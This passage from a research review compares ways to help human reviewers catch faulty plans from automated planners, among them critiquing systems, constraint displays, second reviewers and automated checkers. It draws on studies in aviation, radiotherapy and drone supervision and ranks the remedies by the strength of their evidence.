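Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that did the reverse. Its participants saw wrong diagnoses in training, and afterwards they checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when it was quiet. Plan reviewers would therefore probably need to see examples of each kind of fault that matters. Trainers can't provide examples of faults they haven't foreseen, which is a serious limit when the planner is brittle.

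The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had just looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

The trained group made about a third more checks while no alarm was showing. The researchers didn't count how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't tell whether the training also made them too suspicious. That is plausible, because Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar task and found that failures affected people more than a period of reliable help did.

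An organisation could keep up the effect by planting faulty plans among the real ones. Suppose 2% of plans are faulty and planting raises that to 10%. In the earlier example, where approving a faulty plan is nine times as bad for the reviewer as rejecting a sound one, the best detection rate would rise from 35% to 77%. But the false rejection rate would also rise, from 3% to 23%, so reviewers would spend much more time on sound plans.

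### Letting the person plan and the machine comment

In critiquing, the person works out an answer and the computer comments when it detects a likely mistake. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested this with medical technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. An expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, critiqued one group's work, and a control group had no computer support.

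Across four cases, the group with the critic made far fewer wrong identifications (p < 0.000005). This group also did better on the one case that was partly outside the program's competence, but that difference was only a trend.

Even a trend is encouraging, because incompetent computer planners have made people do worse than they would have alone. Guerlain and colleagues attribute the difference to how the work is divided. The computer checks the person's reasoning for errors, and the person, already working on the problem, has a basis for judging the computer's comments. If a pilot has drawn a route and the program flags turbulence on one leg, the pilot can consider whether a higher altitude would solve the problem instead of dropping the whole route.

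A critic can also fail by giving no warning. In the flight-planning experiment, one pilot drew a route through the gap between two storms without any suggestion from the computer. A critic that relied on the same forecast as the planner would have found no turbulence there and given no warning. The pilot would have been no worse off than with no critic, unless he took the lack of a warning as approval.

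Guerlain and colleagues compared the critic with no help at all, so their experiment can't show that critiquing works better than having the same program propose an answer. Evidence from medical diagnosis suggests that answering first isn't enough by itself. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* describes an evaluation in which 144 doctors diagnosed nine difficult cases, first alone and then with a computer aid. Their accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 50.8%. In another evaluation, 39 doctors worked in the same order, and the average number of important diagnoses they missed fell from 5.06 to 4.61. In the paper's own trial, doctors who received suggestions early improved by 6%, slightly more than the 144 doctors did.

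The aids in those two evaluations were not critics like AIDA. Critiquing may help more because the comments address a particular mistake than because of the order of work. Unrequested comments also reach people who don't suspect a problem. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* cites evidence that critiquing systems change medical practice more than aids that doctors have to consult, though a change in practice doesn't always mean that an error was caught.

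The main drawback is that the person has to do the planning. This is reasonable for a single flight around a storm, but hardly possible when a planner reassigns tasks among four vehicles every 30 seconds.

### Showing what a plan has to satisfy

A constraint display shows a proposed plan against the limits that any workable plan must respect. If a drone has fuel for 60 minutes and a plan gives it tasks lasting 20, 15 and 30 minutes, a reviewer reading a list has to add up the times to notice that the plan needs 65 minutes. If the display draws the tasks as one bar against a line at 60, the reviewer can see at a glance that the plan runs over.

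Many of these displays follow an approach called ecological interface design. The designer maps the system at several levels, from its overall purpose down to its physical parts, then shows how the levels relate. This is meant to help people reason about situations nobody anticipated.

In an experiment by Friesen and colleagues, helicopter pilots chose much better routes when they saw the whole safe area than when they saw one finished route drawn by the planner. This is good evidence that showing the whole safe area can protect people from a planner's limits.

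The display showed the safe area instead of the machine's proposal, though, and reviewers usually need to judge a proposal. A designer could draw the proposed route on top of the safe area, but a pilot might then look only at the route.

A display can only show constraints the computer has data on. If headquarters has removed a target and nobody has entered the change, a strike on it will still look feasible. Limits on time and fuel are also easier to draw for one aircraft than for a team whose tasks depend on each other.

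### Comparing alternative plans

Showing two plans side by side can reveal what the reviewer would give up by choosing either one. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display of this kind from the German Aerospace Center, made for fighter pilots who manage several drones from the cockpit with the help of an automated mission planner.

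The display puts the current plan next to the planner's alternatives. For each plan, it shows the expected chance of mission success at the top, then a figure for how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and another for its risk, and then icons for details such as timing and danger to the drones. The icons are grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. Pilots can also view two plans together on the map and open more detailed information.

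In one example, a plan meets 60% of its objectives, has a risk of 80% and has an expected success rate of 40%. Ernst and colleagues describe the success rate as a sum of the other two figures, but the numbers fit an average of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk. If the planner uses this average, a bold plan that meets 90% of its objectives with a 50% risk would have the same success rate, 70%, as a cautious plan that meets 60% with a 20% risk. Seeing the figures for objectives and risk lets the pilot recognize a choice between boldness and caution that the success rate alone doesn't show.

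Ernst and colleagues worked with fighter pilots to develop the display but have not tested whether it helps pilots catch faulty plans. They planned to have fighter pilots evaluate it next. In earlier simulations, people using displays with the same kind of icons accurately spotted abnormal system states, so this display may help pilots catch faults that the computer can detect.

If a missile site is missing from the planner's data, however, the planner will underestimate the risk and the icons may stay grey. Both alternatives could pass the same site. A good test would give the pilots information that the planner lacks, such as a radio report of a new missile site, and count how often they rejected the plans affected by that information.

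Side-by-side comparison therefore works best for choosing between plans with different strengths. It is less useful for finding a mistake that all the plans share. In Weasel, for example, every proposed arrangement of enemy forces left some approach uncovered.

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes an MIT experiment that also used a comparison display. The display showed the current schedule, the planner's proposal and a version the operator could change. If the operator asked to add a task, the planner tried to fit it in and the display showed the effect on the rest of the schedule. But everyone in the experiment had this display, so the results don't show whether it helped.

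### Letting operators change the planner's goals

That experiment instead tested whether operators do better when they can change the planner's goals. The planner was the auction-based program from the earlier MIT experiments. It normally chose plans by a fixed formula, so it could keep optimizing for the wrong goal after the mission's priorities changed.

Thirty people, only one of whom had served in the military, each commanded four simulated vehicles in two 20-minute missions. In one mission, the orders changed every five minutes. Ten people used the fixed formula. Another ten could choose one of five goals for the planner, such as searching a wide area or saving fuel, and the last ten could choose any combination of the five.

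The three groups did equally well on the mission overall. The group that could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups and was more confident. It also changed the goals an average of 12 times, compared with 28 for the group that had to pick one. The groups did not differ significantly in how busy they were or how satisfied they were with the plans.

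In the study by Clare and colleagues, every weapon launch needed the operator's approval. Operators were not allowed to destroy hostile targets during the first ten minutes of the mission with changing orders, but three did. All three were in the group that could choose only one goal. Clare and colleagues didn't plant faulty plans or measure a detection rate, so these strikes are the closest thing to missed errors in their study.

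The researchers suggest that this group had more chances to go wrong because it had to make many changes. That is plausible, but if three violations fell at random among three groups of ten, all three would land in the same group about 9% of the time.

Adjusting a planner's goals can correct wrong priorities, but it can't supply a relevant fact that the planner lacks. The flight planner did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast, so giving safety more weight would have made it favor the eastern route even more strongly. Some operators in the MIT experiment found its planner hard to steer even with the extra control. One who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

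People may also lower a plan's official score because they want something else from it. Clare and colleagues describe a study by Forest and others in which six people planned drone missions in advance. The version of the planning tool with no adjustable goals produced the best plans, as measured by mission time and the value of the targets. But the participants had also considered risk, and they preferred the version that gave them the most control.

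### Making the reviewer reason before approving

Another possible remedy is to block the "approve" button until the reviewer has answered a question or written a reason. This should make it harder to approve a plan without reading it, but it may not help much if the reviewer can answer by repeating the planner's own explanation.

Explaining one's reasoning aloud doesn't guarantee a good decision. All 30 airline pilots in the flight-planning experiment thought aloud as they worked, yet four of the ten who started with the computer's route chose the dangerous one. In the radiotherapy tests, one therapist described every error aloud and then approved the scans. The evidence from plan review on whether thinking aloud helps is indirect, because neither experiment compared people who did it with people who didn't.

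The wording of the question probably matters. Asking "Why is this route suitable?" prompts the pilot to say that the forecast shows no turbulence, while asking "What would make this route unsafe?" draws attention to the possibility that the storms will move, which the computer left out.

Reminding people of the mission's goals may also help. In the MIT experiment, operators found 11% more targets when their orders changed every five minutes than when they stayed the same. Clare and colleagues suggest the repeated reminders may have contributed. But in the mission with changing orders, operators were also told to concentrate on searching at the start, which could explain the result just as well.

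Requiring reviewers to answer questions takes time, and their answers can become automatic. If each plan comes with a question that takes 20 seconds to answer, and a new plan arrives every 45 seconds, answering takes up 44% of the reviewer's time. Reviewers in a hurry would soon learn to type anything that activates the button.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of faulty plans, and a plan goes ahead only if both approve it. Together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their mistakes are independent, but still 40% if they always miss the same plans.

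Most pairs will fall between these extremes. When both reviewers have the same miss rate *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share of faulty plans that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28% of errors. The second reviewer then catches 30% of the errors the first one missed, compared with 60% if their misses were independent.

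Gopan and colleagues' tests of medical physicists give a rough idea of how correlated real reviewers' misses might be. For the five errors that the physicists caught most and least often, the miss rates were 7%, 8%, 15%, 62% and 100%, with an average of 38%. With these miss rates, two physicists reviewing independently would both miss about 28% of the errors, compared with about 15% if every error were equally hard to catch. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their misses.

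This figure is probably higher than the correlation across all 17 errors in the tests, because the five errors used are the extremes and each rate comes from only a few reviews. Still, two reviewers can miss the same errors without influencing each other if both find those errors hard to catch. None of the physicists caught the wrong CT scan, so adding more physicists with the same information would probably have helped little. A second reviewer who had spoken to the doctor and knew which scan to use could have caught it.

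Reviewers can differ in what they choose to check. Of the five physicists in Court and colleagues' study, three caught all four wrong safety margins, and the other two never commented on margins and caught none. One physicist picked at random would catch 60% of these errors on average, while a random pair would catch 90%, because only one of the ten possible pairs would miss them.

Using two reviewers would also produce many more false alarms. The average physicist wrongly flagged 39% of the correct margins. If a flag from either member of a pair were enough to reject a plan, pairs would wrongly reject at least 63%. The physicists worked alone, so the results for pairs are calculated, not observed. The two reviewers could instead discuss any plan that only one of them flags, but that would take more of their time.

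A machine's plan can also make reviewers' mistakes more alike. More of the military planners made the same omission as Weasel when they used it than when they worked by hand. Two reviewers who start from the same proposal may therefore share a mistake that neither would have made without it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. If there is time, it should help to have the second reviewer look at the problem before seeing the plan or the first reviewer's decision.

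### Adding an automated checker

An automated checker can check every plan in full without fatigue. It is most useful when it works from different information or assumptions than the planner's. A checker that tests a flight against the planner's own forecast will approve the route through the gap between the storms, just as the usual dose check in radiotherapy can pass a plan whose targets are wrong. A checker that shifts each storm's forecast position by a few miles and tests the route again could show that the route is dangerous.

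Checking tools can work well on the errors they check for. Physicists at one radiotherapy clinic found far fewer errors in the reference dose after the clinic introduced such a tool, although other changes at the clinic may have contributed.

People may also come to rely on the automated checker, which is a kind of alarm. In the life-support experiment, 80% of the students who had never seen the aid miss a fault overlooked the first fault it failed to report.

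Suppose, in another invented example, that a checker catches 70% of faulty plans and a reviewer working alone catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent, 12% of faulty plans get past both. If the reviewer relies on the checker and misses 80% of the faulty plans it passes, 24% get past both. That is still much better than the 40% that the reviewer would miss without the checker, but the reviewer's reliance on it accounts for half of the 24%.

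The checker's other drawback is false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 plans are faulty, and the checker flags seven of them along with 5% of the sound ones, reviewers will see about 50 false alarms and seven real faults. They may then start to dismiss its warnings.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The ranking below depends on how directly researchers tested each remedy on plans and how well their experiments isolated its effect. It includes short explanations and checklists because they have stronger evidence than most of the other remedies.

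| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short reason the reviewer can check | 60 operators judging convoy detours, 20 per display | Detection rose from 46% to 81%, with few extra false rejections |
| 2 | Checklist | Physicists and trainees reviewing radiotherapy plans | Detection rose from 68% to 88% for physicists and from 53% to 70% for trainees |
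| 3 | Constraint display | Eight helicopter pilots choosing routes | Best route found 14 times out of 16 instead of six, but without a proposal to review |
| 4 | Automated checker | One radiotherapy clinic, before and after | Fewer dose errors left for physicists to find |
| 5 | Seeing the machine fail in training | 23 students handling faults with an aid | More unreported faults caught, but no more wrong diagnoses |
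| 6 | Critiquing | Medical technologists identifying antibodies | Far fewer errors overall, but only a trend outside the critic's competence |
| 7 | Second reviewer | Calculations from physicists' separate reviews | Probably fewer missed errors, but more false rejections |
| 8 | Adjustable goals | 30 operators supervising four vehicles | Not measured |
| 9 | Side-by-side comparison | Displays for drone operators and fighter pilots | Not measured |
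| 10 | Forced reasoning | Pilots and therapists who spoke their thoughts aloud | Not measured |

Critiquing would rank much higher if the ranking also counted evidence that didn't come from plans, because its overall result is the least likely to be due to chance. Giving reasons ranks first, but that place is less secure than it looks from the numbers, because giving reasons made almost no difference to error detection in the second convoy experiment.
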